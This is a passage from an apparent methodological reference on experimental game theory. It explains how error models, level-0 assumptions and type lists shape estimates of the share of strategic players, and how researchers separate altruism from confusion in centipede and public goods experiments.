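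## Estimating the share of strategic players

Suppose 100 people each choose once among ten options, and 46 of them pick the action that strategic players intend to take. The estimated strategic share depends on what the analyst assumes about errors and about non-strategic players:

| Strategic players | Non-strategic players | Strategic share |
|---|---|---|
| Never err | Choose uniformly | 40% |
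| Tremble at a rate of 0.3 | Choose uniformly | 57% |
| Never err | Choose the predicted action 30% of the time | 23% |

One formula gives all three answers. Let s be the strategic share, ε the tremble rate, m the number of options and b the probability that a non-strategic player picks the predicted action. The expected fraction of choices that match the prediction is then

f = s(1 − ε + ε/m) + (1 − s)b

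and solving for s gives

s = (f − b) / (1 − ε + ε/m − b)

In the first row, s = (0.46 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1) = 0.40. With trembles, the denominator falls to 0.73 − 0.1 = 0.63, which raises the estimate to 0.57. In the last row, the bias explains more of the matches, so s = (0.46 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3) = 0.23.

If non-strategic players choose uniformly, b equals 1/m and the first equation simplifies to

f = 1/m + (1 − 1/m) × s(1 − ε)

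When each person chooses only once, the data determine only the product s(1 − ε), which is 0.4 here, so trembles can't be distinguished from level-0 play. Any share of strategic players s from 40% (with a tremble rate ε of 0) to 100% (with ε of 0.6) fits equally well.

With 100 people, sampling error alone gives the first estimate a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 51%. A larger sample would narrow that interval, but not the range from 40% to 100%. If b is unknown too, the share could be as low as zero, because a group with no strategic players could choose the predicted action 46% of the time.

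### Several choices from each person

Suppose the same 100 people play 20 games of this kind and again match 46% of the predictions, an average of 9.2 each. If 40 people are strategic and never err, they match all 20 predictions and the others match about two each. If 57 people are strategic and tremble at a rate of 0.3, they match about 15 each. If everyone is strategic with a tremble rate of 0.6, most people score between 5 and 13. The analyst can tell these cases apart from the distribution of scores.

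A person's score is also strong evidence of whether they are strategic. Classifying everyone who matches at least 8 of the 20 predictions as strategic would misclassify about one in 2,400 people who choose uniformly at random, and about the same proportion of strategic players with a tremble rate of 0.3.

Repeated choices are much less useful when a bias favours the predicted action in every game. If non-strategic players choose that action 30% of the time, 23% of them will score 8 or more. The experimenter needs games in which the bias favours a different action from the one predicted for strategic players.

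### The mixture likelihood

A cut-off treats a person with 8 matches the same as a person with 20. A mixture model uses the whole record. Let pₖ be the share of type k, and let Pₖ(xᵢg) be the probability that a type-k player makes the choice that person i made in game g. The likelihood is

L = Πᵢ Σₖ pₖ Πg Pₖ(xᵢg)

For each person, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of all their choices, assuming they belong to one type. The analyst repeats this for every type and averages the results, weighting each by that type's share. Multiplying these averages across people gives the likelihood, L. The estimated shares and error rates are the values that maximize L.

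The model assumes that each person keeps the same type in every game, so the product over games sits inside the sum over types. This assumption can fail. In the team-message experiment, the share of people who were clearly level-0 ranged from 4% to 43% across six games.

The same calculation gives the probability that a particular person is strategic. Suppose 57% of people are strategic with a tremble rate of 0.3, and the rest choose uniformly at random. A strategic player is 7.3 times as likely as a random one to choose the matching option (0.73 against 0.1), but only 0.3 times as likely to choose any particular other option (0.03 against 0.1). Each match in place of a miss therefore multiplies the odds that a person is strategic by about 24. The probability of being strategic is 19% for someone with 7 matches, 85% for someone with 8, and 99% for someone with 9.

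When L is at its maximum, the estimated share of each type equals the average of these probabilities over the sample. A person with 8 matches adds 0.85 of a person to the strategic group and 0.15 to the random group.

### Two-person guessing games

A mixture model can separate types only if the types predict different choices. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, designed their 16 games so that the types' predictions differ widely. In these games, 43 of 88 people matched one type's exact predictions at least seven times.

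Each player has a lower limit of 100 or 300, an upper limit of 500 or 900, and a target of 0.5, 0.7, 1.3 or 1.5. The computer moves any guess outside the limits to the nearest limit. If e is the distance between a player's guess and their target times the partner's guess, the player earns

max(0, 200 − e) + max(0, 100 − e/10)

points. A perfect guess earns 300 points, and a guess that misses by 50 earns 245. Participants received 4 cents per point for five randomly drawn games, about $33 on average.

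In one of the games, a player with limits of 300 and 500 and a target of 0.7 faces a partner with limits of 100 and 900 and a target of 1.5:

| Type | Expects the partner to guess | Guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | 500 on average, the middle of the partner's range | 0.7 × 500 = 350 |
| Level-2 | 1.5 × 400 = 600, as a level-1 partner would | 0.7 × 600 = 420 |
| Level-3 | 1.5 × 350 = 525, as a level-2 partner would | 0.7 × 525 = 367.5 |
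| Equilibrium | 750 | 0.7 × 750 = 525, reduced to the limit of 500 |

The equilibrium depends on whether the product of the two targets is above or below one. Here it is 1.05, which pushes guesses up until one player reaches an upper limit. If the partner's target were 1.4, the product would be 0.98 and the equilibrium guess would drop from 500 to 300. The level-2 guess would fall only from 420 to 392, and the level-1 guess would stay the same.

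These games also make level-1 choices less ambiguous. In the ordinary guessing contest, a player can reach the level-1 choice by multiplying the middle of their own scale by the target. In this example, that shortcut gives 0.7 × 400 = 280, which the computer would raise to 300. To reach 350, the player has to use the partner's limits. A level-1 player still ignores the partner's target, so they would not count as strategic under Wright and Leyton-Brown's stricter definition.

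Costa-Gomes and Crawford's model has seven types. Besides the four in the table, it includes D1, the type with the high tremble rate in the earlier study of 18 games, and D2, which does one more round of elimination. The seventh, Sophisticated, best responds to what the other participants actually did. Any two types make different predictions in at least 8 of the 16 games, and in nearly 12 on average.

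Accidental matches are rare because the players could choose from at least 200 whole numbers in each game. Bland's online book chapter *Application: Level-k Models* found that almost all guesses in these data were multiples of 10. But even someone who picked at random from 20 round numbers in every game would match a given type seven or more times only about six times in a million.

### Spike-logit errors

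The 43 people often made exactly the guess that their type predicts, but their other guesses were sometimes far from it. A plain logit model cannot easily produce this pattern. A level-1 player expects to earn almost as much from guessing 351 as from guessing 350, so the model makes both about equally likely. For exact guesses to be common, λ would have to be so high that large mistakes almost never happened.

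Costa-Gomes and Crawford therefore used a spike-logit error model. With probability 1 − ε, the player makes the type's exact guess, to within 0.5. Otherwise the player makes a logit quantal response over the rest of the allowed range. The probability of a guess x that misses is approximately

ε × exp(λu(x)) / Σ exp(λu(z))

where u(x) is the expected payoff given the type's belief and the sum runs over all the guesses z that miss. (They used a continuous version of this formula.) Here ε is the probability of missing the exact prediction, so the best estimate of it is the fraction of games in which the person missed.

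Suppose someone matches a type's prediction in half of the games, the range of possible guesses contains about 200 numbers, and λ is zero. The model gives the predicted number a probability of 50% and every other number about 0.25%, so an exact match is about 200 times as likely as any particular miss. With a higher λ, a guess close to the prediction is stronger evidence for the type than a distant one, but an exact match is still much stronger evidence than either.

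They fitted this model to each person separately and assigned the person to the type with the highest likelihood. Unlike in a mixture model, someone who fits two types almost equally well counts entirely towards one of them. The model without the spike fitted significantly worse for at least 81 of the 88 people. Making errors depend on their cost improved the fit significantly for only 34 people at the 5% level, so for most people a spike with uniform errors did about as well. These tests are approximate because the simpler models set a parameter to its limit. Someone with 12 exact matches also leaves only four misses for judging whether costlier errors are rarer.

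The model also assumes that errors in different games are independent, which may not be true even of people who clearly match a type. The eight people who matched equilibrium missed it 44 times in the games where it differed from level-3, always in the direction of the level-3 guess. The equilibrium guess was often at the edge of the allowed range, where a miss can go only one way, but most of these people also missed much more often when one player's target was above 1 and the other's was below 1. Costa-Gomes and Crawford suspect many of them were using a mixture of the two rules.

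### Using other people's choices as rival types

Every participant has a best-fitting type, even one who follows none of the types in the model. To check for such participants, Costa-Gomes and Crawford treated each participant's 16 guesses as the predictions of a new type, called a pseudotype. For each participant, they then compared how well the estimated type and the other 87 participants' pseudotypes explained the guesses.

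This test can reveal a type that the model leaves out. If several people follow the same missing rule, their guesses should predict each other better than any type in the model does. The researchers looked for clusters of such people and found five, containing 11 people. The four people in two of these clusters probably followed hybrids of level-3 and equilibrium. No cluster was large enough to suggest that the model had missed a common type.

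The test can also show that someone fits a type only by accident. If an estimated type is no better than a pseudotype, each pseudotype has about a one in eight chance of beating all seven types in the model, so about 11 of the 87 should do so by luck. For 15 people, 12 or more pseudotypes beat the estimated type, so the researchers stopped assigning those people to that type.

The test is better at finding accidental matches than missing types, because a pseudotype copies its owner's mistakes as well as their rule. If two people share a missing rule but each follows it in only half of the 16 games, both follow it in four games on average, so their guesses may predict each other poorly. The test also cannot detect a rule that only one person uses.

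The number of people in each type changed a lot as the criteria became stricter:

| Type | At least 7 exact matches | Best-fitting type | Significantly better than random | After the rival-type test | With record of clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | 20 | 43 | 37 | 27 | 29 |
| Level-2 | 12 | 20 | 20 | 17 | 14 |
| Level-3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Equilibrium | 8 | 14 | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Other types | 0 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
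| Unclassified | 45 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 33 |
| Share classified | 49% | 100% | 89% | 66% | 63% |

(For the last column, the researchers also used a record of which limits and targets most of the participants had clicked on to reveal.)

All of these types respond to a belief about the partner, so an analyst could report a strategic share anywhere from 49% to 100% from the same 88 people. The 100% figure is uninformative because the model has no non-strategic type. The 63% figure is more credible, but some of the unclassified people may have been strategic players who made many errors or followed an unusual rule. If level-1 players do not count as strategic, the share in the final column is only 26 of 88 people, or 30%.

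These percentages describe people who had passed a test on the rules. About a fifth of the participants in the main sessions did not go on to play, nearly all because they failed the test. The strategic share among everyone who came to the laboratory was probably lower.

### Looking for a pattern instead of a type

Hahn, Goswami and Mela (2015), in *A Bayesian Hierarchical Model for Inferring Player Strategy Types*, criticise mixture models with a fixed list of types because the list may be wrong, and point to the 33 people whom Costa-Gomes and Crawford left unclassified. They instead test whether a person's choices across several guessing contests follow a pattern that any level of reasoning would produce, without assigning the person to a level.

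Suppose a player expects level-0 players to choose μ on average, and the target is p times the group's average. A level-1 player chooses pμ and a level-2 player chooses p²μ. A player who expects half the others to be level-0 and half to be level-1 does best by choosing 0.5pμ + 0.5p²μ. Every such rule is a sum of positive multiples of powers of p, so as p rises from 0 to 1, the player's choice must start at zero and rise in a straight line or a curve that gets steeper. This is true for any μ, so each person can have a different belief about level-0 players.

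Hahn and colleagues recruited 106 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person chose a number for six values of p (0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 1) on a single screen, and could revise all six before submitting them. The winner of each contest received $50. Hahn and colleagues fitted a flexible curve to each person's numbers and assumed that the numbers were scattered around it with some error. They also assumed that small errors were more likely than large ones and that some people were more precise than others. Unlike logit errors, these errors did not depend on payoffs.

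An estimated 26% of people had a curve with the right shape, well below the 56% that the researchers had assumed on average before seeing the data. Most people's curves (87%) started at zero, but only about 30% of those curves bent upwards.

Hahn and colleagues describe the 26% as an upper bound on the share who reason in levels, because other rules can also produce an upward curve. Many participants had copied the numbers in the instruction video for p = 0.3 and p = 0.4, and some of them may have produced an upward curve without reasoning in levels.

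But the figure may also be too low, because it depends heavily on a small feature of the data. A level-1 player's choices lie exactly on a straight line, so a small error can bend the curve the wrong way. Almost a quarter of the participants had a probability between 40% and 60% of having the right shape. Several others raised their number by the same amount at each step, although the last step, from 0.7 to 1, is three times as large as the others. Someone who chose 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 would fail for this reason, even though a level-1 player with μ = 50 would choose the same numbers except for a final 50 instead of 40.

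The method also treats careful and careless people differently. It gave one participant, whose numbers lay almost perfectly on a curve of the wrong shape, a 1.4% chance of being a level-k thinker. It gave another, with a similar trend but more scattered numbers, a 32% chance, because the scatter could have hidden the right shape. When the data are noisy, the estimate depends more on the researchers' initial assumption of 56%, so the estimated share could rise just because people were careless.

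The 26% is also not an upper limit on the strategic share as this reference defines it. A player who guessed the average in each contest separately and responded to each guess would be strategic, even if the guesses did not come from levels of reasoning and the resulting curve had the wrong shape. Among participants, 72% chose higher numbers when p was higher, as most people who thought about the average would. However, a player who multiplied a favourite number by p would do the same.

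The three studies differ in most of the assumptions that affect the estimate:

| | Costa-Gomes and colleagues | Costa-Gomes and Crawford | Hahn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices per person | 18, with two to four options | 16, with at least 200 options | 6, from 0 to 100 |
| Errors | Uniform, with one rate per type | Spike-logit, fitted to each person | Scattered around each person's curve |
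| Level-0 | A uniform belief, with no actual players | A uniform belief, with no actual players | A different average belief for each person |
| People who fit no type | Assigned to a type anyway | Left unclassified after further tests | Allowed to follow any smooth curve |
| Main result | 72% strategic from choices alone, not counting level-1 | 63% classified, including level-1 | 26% consistent with reasoning in levels |

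The three results do not all measure the same quantity, and the participants also differed. The first two studies used university students who had passed a test on the rules. Only 34% of Hahn and colleagues' participants correctly solved a short arithmetic puzzle, and those who did were about 20 percentage points more likely to have a curve of the right shape.

### Signs that an estimate is unreliable

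When two types have similar predicted choices, a small change in the model or the data can shift a large estimated share of players from one type to the other. In the 18 games that Costa-Gomes and colleagues used, the predicted choices of level-2 and D1 players differ in only two. Suppose a level-2 player has a tremble rate of 0.2 and both of those games have two options. The player then makes the level-2 choice 90% of the time in each game. There is an 18% chance that the player makes the level-2 choice in one game and the D1 choice in the other, which gives the analyst no reason to prefer either type. Level-1 players and optimists have the same predicted choices in all 18 games.

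When the researchers added the record of clicks, the most likely type changed for 16 of the 45 students, not counting those the model had labelled "level-1 or optimist". Ten of the 16 became level-1, including six who had been level-2. An analyst can find this problem before running the experiment by counting the games in which each pair of types makes different predictions.

Adding a type can also make another one almost disappear. Costa-Gomes and colleagues compare two similarly designed studies by Stahl and Wilson. The 1994 study assigned 18 of the 35 people it confidently classified to level-2. The 1995 study added a type called Worldly, which responds to a mixture of level-1 and equilibrium players, and assigned 17 of 38 people to it and only one to level-2. In the two-person guessing games, a Worldly player would usually guess between the level-1 and level-2 predictions. Only one of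 the 88 people did so in at least ten of the 16 games, so Costa-Gomes and Crawford suspect that the 1995 result was wrong. The switch would not change the strategic share because both types are strategic, but it would if one of them were non-strategic.

Including a random type causes a different problem, because players whose rule the model leaves out can be classified as random. Suppose someone makes the equilibrium choice in all 20 games, but the model includes only random players and level-1 players with a tremble rate of 0.3. With ten options per game, the equilibrium choice might match the level-1 prediction in three games. This person's choices would then be about two million times as likely from a random player as from a level-1 player, so the model would classify someone who reasoned perfectly as non-strategic with near certainty. Similarly, players who pass in the centipede game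 out of generosity can look random in a model whose types care only about money.

The analyst should therefore check whether the people in the random group behave randomly. With ten options, two players who choose uniformly at random should make the same choice in about one game in ten. If some pairs agree much more often, they probably share a rule or a bias. The rival-type test is a systematic way to look for such pairs. The analyst should still include the random type, because random players may otherwise be classified as an error-prone strategic type such as D1.

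Finally, the analyst should refit the model with a different error term and see which estimates move. Bland did this with the data from the two-person guessing games, using types from level-1 to level-5:

| Error model | Level-1 share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Spike-logit, same parameters for everyone | 57% | 47% to 68% |
| Spike-logit, different parameters for each person | 60% | 49% to 71% |
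| Logit without a spike, with players expecting errors from lower levels | 47% | 34% to 60% |

Letting people differ in precision hardly changed the result. The third model gives a lower share, but it also changes what players believe, so the change in errors may not be the only cause. Levels 2 to 5 each received between 12% and 15%, with ranges from almost zero to about 40%. Bland's prior treated all the levels alike, and the data did little to separate these four. The analyst could report the level-1 share from this model but not the split among the higher levels. None of the three models has a level-0 type, so all of them assume a strategic share of 100%.

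Researchers can check how well the data identify the strategic share by fixing it at 10%, 20% and so on, re-estimating everything else each time and comparing the likelihoods. In the opening example, with one choice per person, the likelihood is the same from 40% to 100%. It should have a clear peak with 20 choices per person, if the predicted choices differ between types.

The analyst can simulate data under one error model with a known share of strategic players, then estimate that share under another. If the true share is 60% and the estimates average 40%, the mismatch between error models has biased the estimates by 20 percentage points, which the confidence interval does not account for. In that case the analyst should report the range of estimates across plausible error models and level-0 rules. Testing in separate tasks whether participants can best respond may help narrow the range.

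## Telling errors apart from concern for others

Most of the models so far assume that players care only about their own money. In such a model, a generous choice must be either a mistake or a bet that generosity will earn them more later. If the model lets players care about each other, the same choice can be deliberate kindness. Researchers have debated these explanations mostly in the centipede game and the public goods game.

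### Three reasons to pass

In the centipede game, two players take turns either taking the larger share of a growing pot or passing. One version has six decisions instead of four. It starts with the same shares of 40 and 10 cents, which double and switch players with each pass. If nobody takes, the first player gets $25.60 and the second $6.40.

As in the shorter version, reasoning backwards from the last decision implies that a selfish first player should take the 40 cents at the start, but hardly anyone does. In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992), only 37 of 662 games ended at the first decision. According to the teaching site EconPort, the first player took immediately in 1% of games with six decisions, 7% of those with four and 15% of those with higher stakes. Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science* (1994) reported that only one of the 138 participants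 took at every opportunity.

A player may pass by mistake or out of concern for the other player, since passing in this game costs little money compared with what the other player gains. At the last of four decisions, passing costs the second player 160 cents and gives the first player an extra 560, so a second player who values the first player's money at more than two sevenths of their own will pass.

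Passing can also be a selfish bet. Suppose a player can take an amount X now. If the player passes and the opponent takes, the player gets X/2. If the opponent passes too, the player can take 4X at their next turn. Passing has a higher expected payoff than taking if the opponent will pass with a probability above one in seven, since at one in seven the expected payoff from passing is (6/7) × X/2 + (1/7) × 4X = X.

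McKelvey and Palfrey combined kindness with this bet. They assumed that 5% of players are altruists who always pass, and that everyone knows this. A selfish player then has a reason to pass early and be mistaken for an altruist, because an opponent who expects another pass may pass as well. The equilibrium of the four-decision game with 5% altruists and no errors compares with the data as follows:

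| Decision | Predicted share who take | Observed share who take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 7% |
| 2 | 65% | 38% |
| 3 | 86% | 65% |
| 4 | 86% | 75% |

At the second decision, selfish players pass 32% of the time. The rest take and leave the game, so the share of altruists among second players rises from one in 20 at the start to one in seven at the last decision. For the same reason, the 25% who passed at the last decision in the experiment are not a fair sample of all players.

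The model predicts that taking becomes more common as the pot grows, but it gives zero probability to taking at the first decision, so it cannot fit the data without errors. McKelvey and Palfrey therefore added noise to both actions and beliefs. In their account, 95% of players are strategic and the other 5% pass regardless of what they expect the opponent to do. That 5% is non-strategic by the definition used here, even though these players aren't confused. A QRE with selfish players would instead treat their passes as mistakes by strategic players.

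### Removing the altruist's motive

If altruism explains passing, people should stop passing when it no longer increases the players' total payoff. Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey (1996) tested this in *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*, using a pot that never grows. The first player can end the game with an equal split, and each pass lets the next player end it with a more unequal split in their own favour. A player who cares equally about both players' money is indifferent between taking and passing, and one who cares somewhat more about their own has no altruistic reason to pass.

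People still passed often. Early on, fewer than half of the games ended at the first decision, though players moved closer to equilibrium with experience. Fey and colleagues compared several versions of QRE with several models in which players intend to take at every opportunity but sometimes err. One version of QRE fitted best and reproduced all the main features of the data.

This is good evidence against altruism as a general explanation for passing. But the passes may not have been mistakes, since a selfish player who expects the opponent to pass also has a reason to pass. In a later comparison by Toshiji Kawagoe and Hirokazu Takizawa, a level-k model fitted constant-sum games about as well as QRE did, and it fitted games with a growing pot better than a version of QRE that included altruists.

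Taking is also ambiguous in the constant-sum game, because a player who takes at the first decision may have worked out the equilibrium, want an equal split or be avoiding risk.

### Sixteen games designed to separate the explanations

Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola (2016), in *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games*, argued that neither the growing-pot game nor the constant-sum game can separate the main explanations. Most theories predict passing until the middle or the end in the growing-pot game, and they mostly predict early taking in the constant-sum game. The researchers therefore designed 16 games with six decisions each. The pot grows in eight of them, stays constant in two, shrinks in two, and both rises and falls in four. Half of the 16 games start with an equal split.

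The participants were 151 people at the University of the Basque Country. Each kept the same role throughout and received no feedback between games. For every game they chose one of four plans: take at the first, second or third opportunity, or never take.

Two of the growing-pot games show why the variety helps. An altruist who wants the largest total should never take in either game. In the original game, 4% of first players took immediately and 22% never took. In the other, where the total still grows but the first player has much less to gain from continuing, 66% took immediately and 7% never took. Across all eight growing-pot games, the altruist's plan matched 12% of choices, about half of what random choice would match.

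Iriberri and colleagues then fitted a mixture model. With uniform errors, they estimated one tremble rate for each type. With spike-logit errors, a player who departs from the type's plan is less likely to make a costly mistake. (The QRE type has its own logit errors in both versions.) The estimated shares were:

| Type | Uniform errors | Spike-logit errors |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 9% | 10% |
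| Altruist (wants the largest total) | 2% | 1% |
| Inequity-averse (wants the smallest gap) | 3% | 2% |
| Efficient (avoids outcomes that another outcome would improve for both) | 0% | Not included |
| Optimist (hopes for the highest payoff) | 3% | 3% |
| Level-1 | 29% | 41% |
| Level-2 | 18% | 8% |
| Level-3 | 10% | 6% |
| QRE | 28% | 29% |

Under both error models, level-k types account for a little over half of people and QRE for nearly 30%. The model also assigned most people to a single type with high probability, so level-k and QRE seem to describe different people. The split between levels is much less certain, because the level-1 share rises from 29% to 41% when the error model makes costlier errors rarer.

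About 94% of people count as strategic under either error model if level-1 players are included. Without them, the share is 65% with uniform errors and 53% with spike-logit errors. The 94% may be too high because the model has no type that chooses at random, so some players classed as level-k may have had no strategy. With uniform errors, the three level-k types had tremble rates of around 60%, so these players followed their type's plan only about 55% of the time when it was unique.

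The label is misleading for the 3% who appear to dislike inequality, because their estimated tremble rate was 100%, which means that in this model they chose completely at random. An analyst who reported only the share would count them as people who care about fairness.

### When a preference is too weak to matter

The altruist in that table cares as much about the opponent's money as about their own, which few people do. Iriberri and colleagues therefore also let the data determine how much altruists care. Such a player values a payoff at

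own money + γ × opponent's money

and expects the opponent to have the same preferences. They allowed for different strengths of inequity aversion in a similar way.

With uniform errors, the two social types now made up 14% of people, and the equilibrium type almost disappeared. But γ was only about 0.22, below the two sevenths (0.29) needed to pass at the end of the original game. At that value, the predictions for an altruist differed from those for a selfish equilibrium player in only 6 of the 32 combinations of game and role. For the inequity-averse type, they differed in only two. People who had been classified as selfish equilibrium players could therefore be reclassified as "altruists" without any change in their predicted behaviour. They may care a little about others, but such weak concern explains hardly any of the passing.

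The researchers also tested McKelvey and Palfrey's idea that selfish players pass because they believe some others are altruists. Between 8% and 11% of people fitted this description, and including them mostly reduced the estimated shares of level-1 and level-2 players. However, in the best-fitting version, they believed that 68% of others were altruists, compared with the 5% that McKelvey and Palfrey had assumed and the 1% or 2% estimated in this experiment. These people may be better described as level-k players with an unusual belief.

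As a further check, Iriberri and colleagues left out one game at a time, classified each person using the other 15 games, and predicted their choices in the omitted game. The mixture predicted about 47% of individual choices correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. It did better than level-k types alone and much better than QRE alone. The classifications were fairly stable, with 117 of the 151 people keeping the same type in at least 12 of the 16 estimations.

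At least one study has found a larger role for altruism. Paul Healy asked participants in three growing-pot games how they valued the possible outcomes and what they expected others to do, and found that social preferences mattered. Iriberri and colleagues reply that a growing pot exaggerates the role of altruism. This is a fair objection to generalising from Healy's games, but it also means that their own low estimate applies to games in which generosity was often pointless. Altruism could still explain some of the passing in games where passing helps the other player a lot.

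### Choosing a plan or deciding turn by turn

The participants in these 16 games chose a whole plan in advance, whereas McKelvey and Palfrey's players decided turn by turn. A plan gives the analyst more information, because a game played in turns stops as soon as someone takes, but choosing in advance can also change how people play.

Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, had 192 people play six centipede games using three methods. Players chose one of four plans, as in the Basque experiment, marked "stop" or "continue" in advance for each of their three decisions, or played in turns. On a scale where 1 to 6 is the decision at which someone took and 7 means nobody did, the average was 4.00 with the four plans and 3.86 with each of the other methods.

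The difference is small but statistically significant, and altruism is an unlikely explanation because the payoffs were the same. A cognitive hierarchy explains the difference through level-0 players. If they choose at random, they take at the first opportunity 25% of the time when choosing among four plans and 50% of the time when deciding separately each time. Higher-level players expect some opponents to be level-0, so they also wait longer when everyone chooses among four plans.

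This explanation is incomplete. Hu and colleagues used a pilot study to choose three games in which the effect should be large and three in which it should be small, but the effects did not follow that pattern. Turn-by-turn play also always came last, so experience could have influenced it. Still, a previous experiment that assigned each method to different people also found that players took earlier under turn-by-turn play in three of four games.

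Adding logit errors to the hierarchy improved the fit and better explained the sizes of the effects. It also cut the estimated share of non-strategic (level-0) players from 29% to 2%, because the estimated average level rose from 1.25 to about 4.0. Both versions assume that everyone is selfish, so a player who passed to be kind would probably count as level-0 in the version without errors and as an error-prone strategic player in the version with them.

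### Kindness and confusion in public goods games

In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much of their money to put into a common fund. Suppose five people have $10 each, and every dollar in the fund pays 50 cents to each of them. Someone who gives a dollar gets back 50 cents, so giving it costs them 50 cents and earns the other four $2 in total. If everyone gives everything, each person ends up with $25. But whatever the others do, a selfish person earns the most by giving nothing.

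People usually give a substantial amount, especially in early rounds. This could reflect generosity or mistakes. Harbaugh and Krause (2000), in *Children's Altruism in Public Good and Dictator Experiments*, point out that because the selfish choice is to give nothing and nobody can give a negative amount, every mistake looks like altruism. If selfish players make mistakes 20% of the time, and each mistake is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $10, they will give 10% of their money on average.

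Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, tried to measure confusion by removing the reason to be kind. In one version of the game, people earned points as usual, but their pay depended only on their rank within the group. Each rank had a fixed prize, so giving could not increase the group's total earnings. Giving also lowered the giver's score by half a point and raised everyone else's by half a point, so it could only lower the giver's rank. Andreoni interpreted any remaining giving as confusion.

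A third version paid people in the ordinary way but also told them their rank, to check whether knowing it affected giving. Andreoni concluded that about half of all cooperation came from people who knew they could earn more by giving nothing but gave anyway.

Payment by rank removes kindness as a motive, but it also turns the game into a contest, which could make people more competitive or make the advantage of keeping their money easier to see. Someone confused by the ordinary game might understand the ranked one, so the estimate of confusion would be too low.

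### Playing with computers

Replacing the other people with computers removes the reason to be kind without creating a contest. Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, compared ordinary groups with groups in which one person played with computers whose contributions were fixed in advance. That person's giving benefited nobody else and could not influence what the computers gave later.

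People again gave computers about half as much as they gave in ordinary groups. Houser and Kurzban attributed this half to confusion and found that confusion was greater in early rounds. Less confusion in later rounds could explain the entire decline in giving over the experiment. Andreoni had instead suspected that people became less generous because others did not return their kindness.

Later experiments found that confusion can also look like a considered response to others. Researchers often ask people how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the rest of the group. Those who would give more when others give more are called conditional cooperators, and they are usually thought to want to reciprocate or be fair. Ferraro and Vossler (2010), in *The Source and Significance of Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, and Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) asked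 people these questions when their partners were computers. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, people divided into similar types even though nobody else could benefit. Some may have misunderstood the payoffs, and others may have anchored on the number in the question, choosing an amount close to it although it was irrelevant to their earnings.

Burton-Chellew and colleagues also found that people who misunderstood how to maximize their income tended to give more, and that correct answers to the usual test questions did not guarantee understanding.

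The estimates from computer partners depend on some doubtful assumptions. People may be used to matching what others give and do the same with a computer out of habit, even if they understand the payoffs. Playing with a computer may also be confusing in itself. Both would make the estimate of confusion too high. The difference between giving to people and giving to computers may also reflect strategy rather than kindness. In a repeated game, a selfish player may give early to encourage others to give later, but has no such reason to give when the computers' contributions are fixed.

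The share of giving that comes from confusion can also differ from the share of people who are confused. Suppose 20 out of 100 people give all their money because they are confused, 40 give half of theirs out of kindness, and 40 give nothing. Confusion then accounts for half of the giving, but the confused people are a third of the givers and a fifth of the group.

None of these figures gives the share of players who are strategic, either. If the game is played only once, a selfish person can work out that giving nothing is best, and a kind person may give, both without forming any belief about the others.

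### Making errors and preferences predict different choices

If errors and kindness lead to the same choice, a larger sample will not separate them. The experimenter has to change the payoffs so that the two explanations predict different changes in behaviour. One way is to keep the cost of giving the same and vary how much others benefit.

Suppose giving costs the player 10 cents and the other person gains either 20 or 80 cents. With logit errors, two kinds of player would give this often:

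| Player | Other gains 20 cents | Other gains 80 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, λ = 0.05 | 38% | 38% |
| Values the other's money at a quarter of their own, λ = 0.1 | 38% | 73% |

An analyst who saw only the version with a gain of 20 cents could not tell careless selfish players from more careful kind ones. The version with a gain of 80 cents separates them clearly, because a selfish player's costs are the same in both versions.

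Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002) varied the return to the giver separately from the return to others in public goods games that people played once. People generally gave more when others benefited more, which random error cannot explain. They estimated altruism and logit errors together and found that altruism varied in strength between people. The method is less reliable if confused players react to larger numbers in the instructions, so a version with computer partners would be a useful check.

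The experimenter can also move the selfish choice away from the end of the range. If it is $5 on a scale from $0 to $10, uniform trembles no longer change the average, while kindness still raises it. A centipede game in which the pot shrinks with each pass has a similar advantage. Someone who wants the largest total should take immediately, so that kind of altruism can't explain a pass.

An experimenter can separate kindness from strategic giving by comparing a one-shot game between strangers with a repeated game, or by looking at the last decision of a centipede game, where passing cannot influence what the opponent does. Asking everyone what they would do at that decision avoids studying only the players who reach it. If the experimenter then raises the opponent's gain from a pass without changing what it costs the player, altruists should pass more often, while selfish players should pass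 by mistake as often as before.

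## Checking the estimated share with further tasks

Every estimate of the strategic share so far depends on an error model. An experimenter can check an estimate without using another error model by giving the same people a further task in which strategic and non-strategic players should perform differently.

### Playing against one's own past choices

Fragiadakis, Knoepfle and Niederle (2016), in *Who is Strategic?*, had Stanford undergraduates play 20 two-person guessing games without feedback. About half of the games came from Costa-Gomes and Crawford's experiment. They assigned a person to a type if at least 8 of the 20 guesses (40%) were within 0.5 of that type's predictions. Only 45 of the 150 participants matched a type: 15 matched equilibrium, 14 level-1, 10 level-2, 2 level-3 and 4 D1. A mixture model with a random type would probably have assigned many of the other 105 to that random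 type.

The participants knew there would be a second phase but not what it involved. In it, they saw the same 20 games again, on average about 45 minutes after first playing each one. The experimenters paid 63 of them for repeating their earlier guesses as closely as possible. Another 76 switched to their partner's role and played against a computer that repeated their own earlier guesses. Neither group could see those guesses.

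Suppose someone guessed 350 in the first phase, in a game where the partner's target was 1.5. The best answer is 350 again in the repeat task and 1.5 × 350 = 525 in the best-response task.

Anyone who follows a fixed rule should be able to apply it again and repeat the guess, even if the rule ignores the partner. The best-response task also requires people to see that their old guess now matters because it is their opponent's choice. The numbers who succeeded in at least 8 of the 20 games were:

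| | Repeated their guesses | Best responded to their guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted a known type | 13 of 18 (72%) | 21 of 26 (81%) |
| Fitted no type | 18 of 45 (40%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Everyone | 31 of 63 (49%) | 31 of 76 (41%) |

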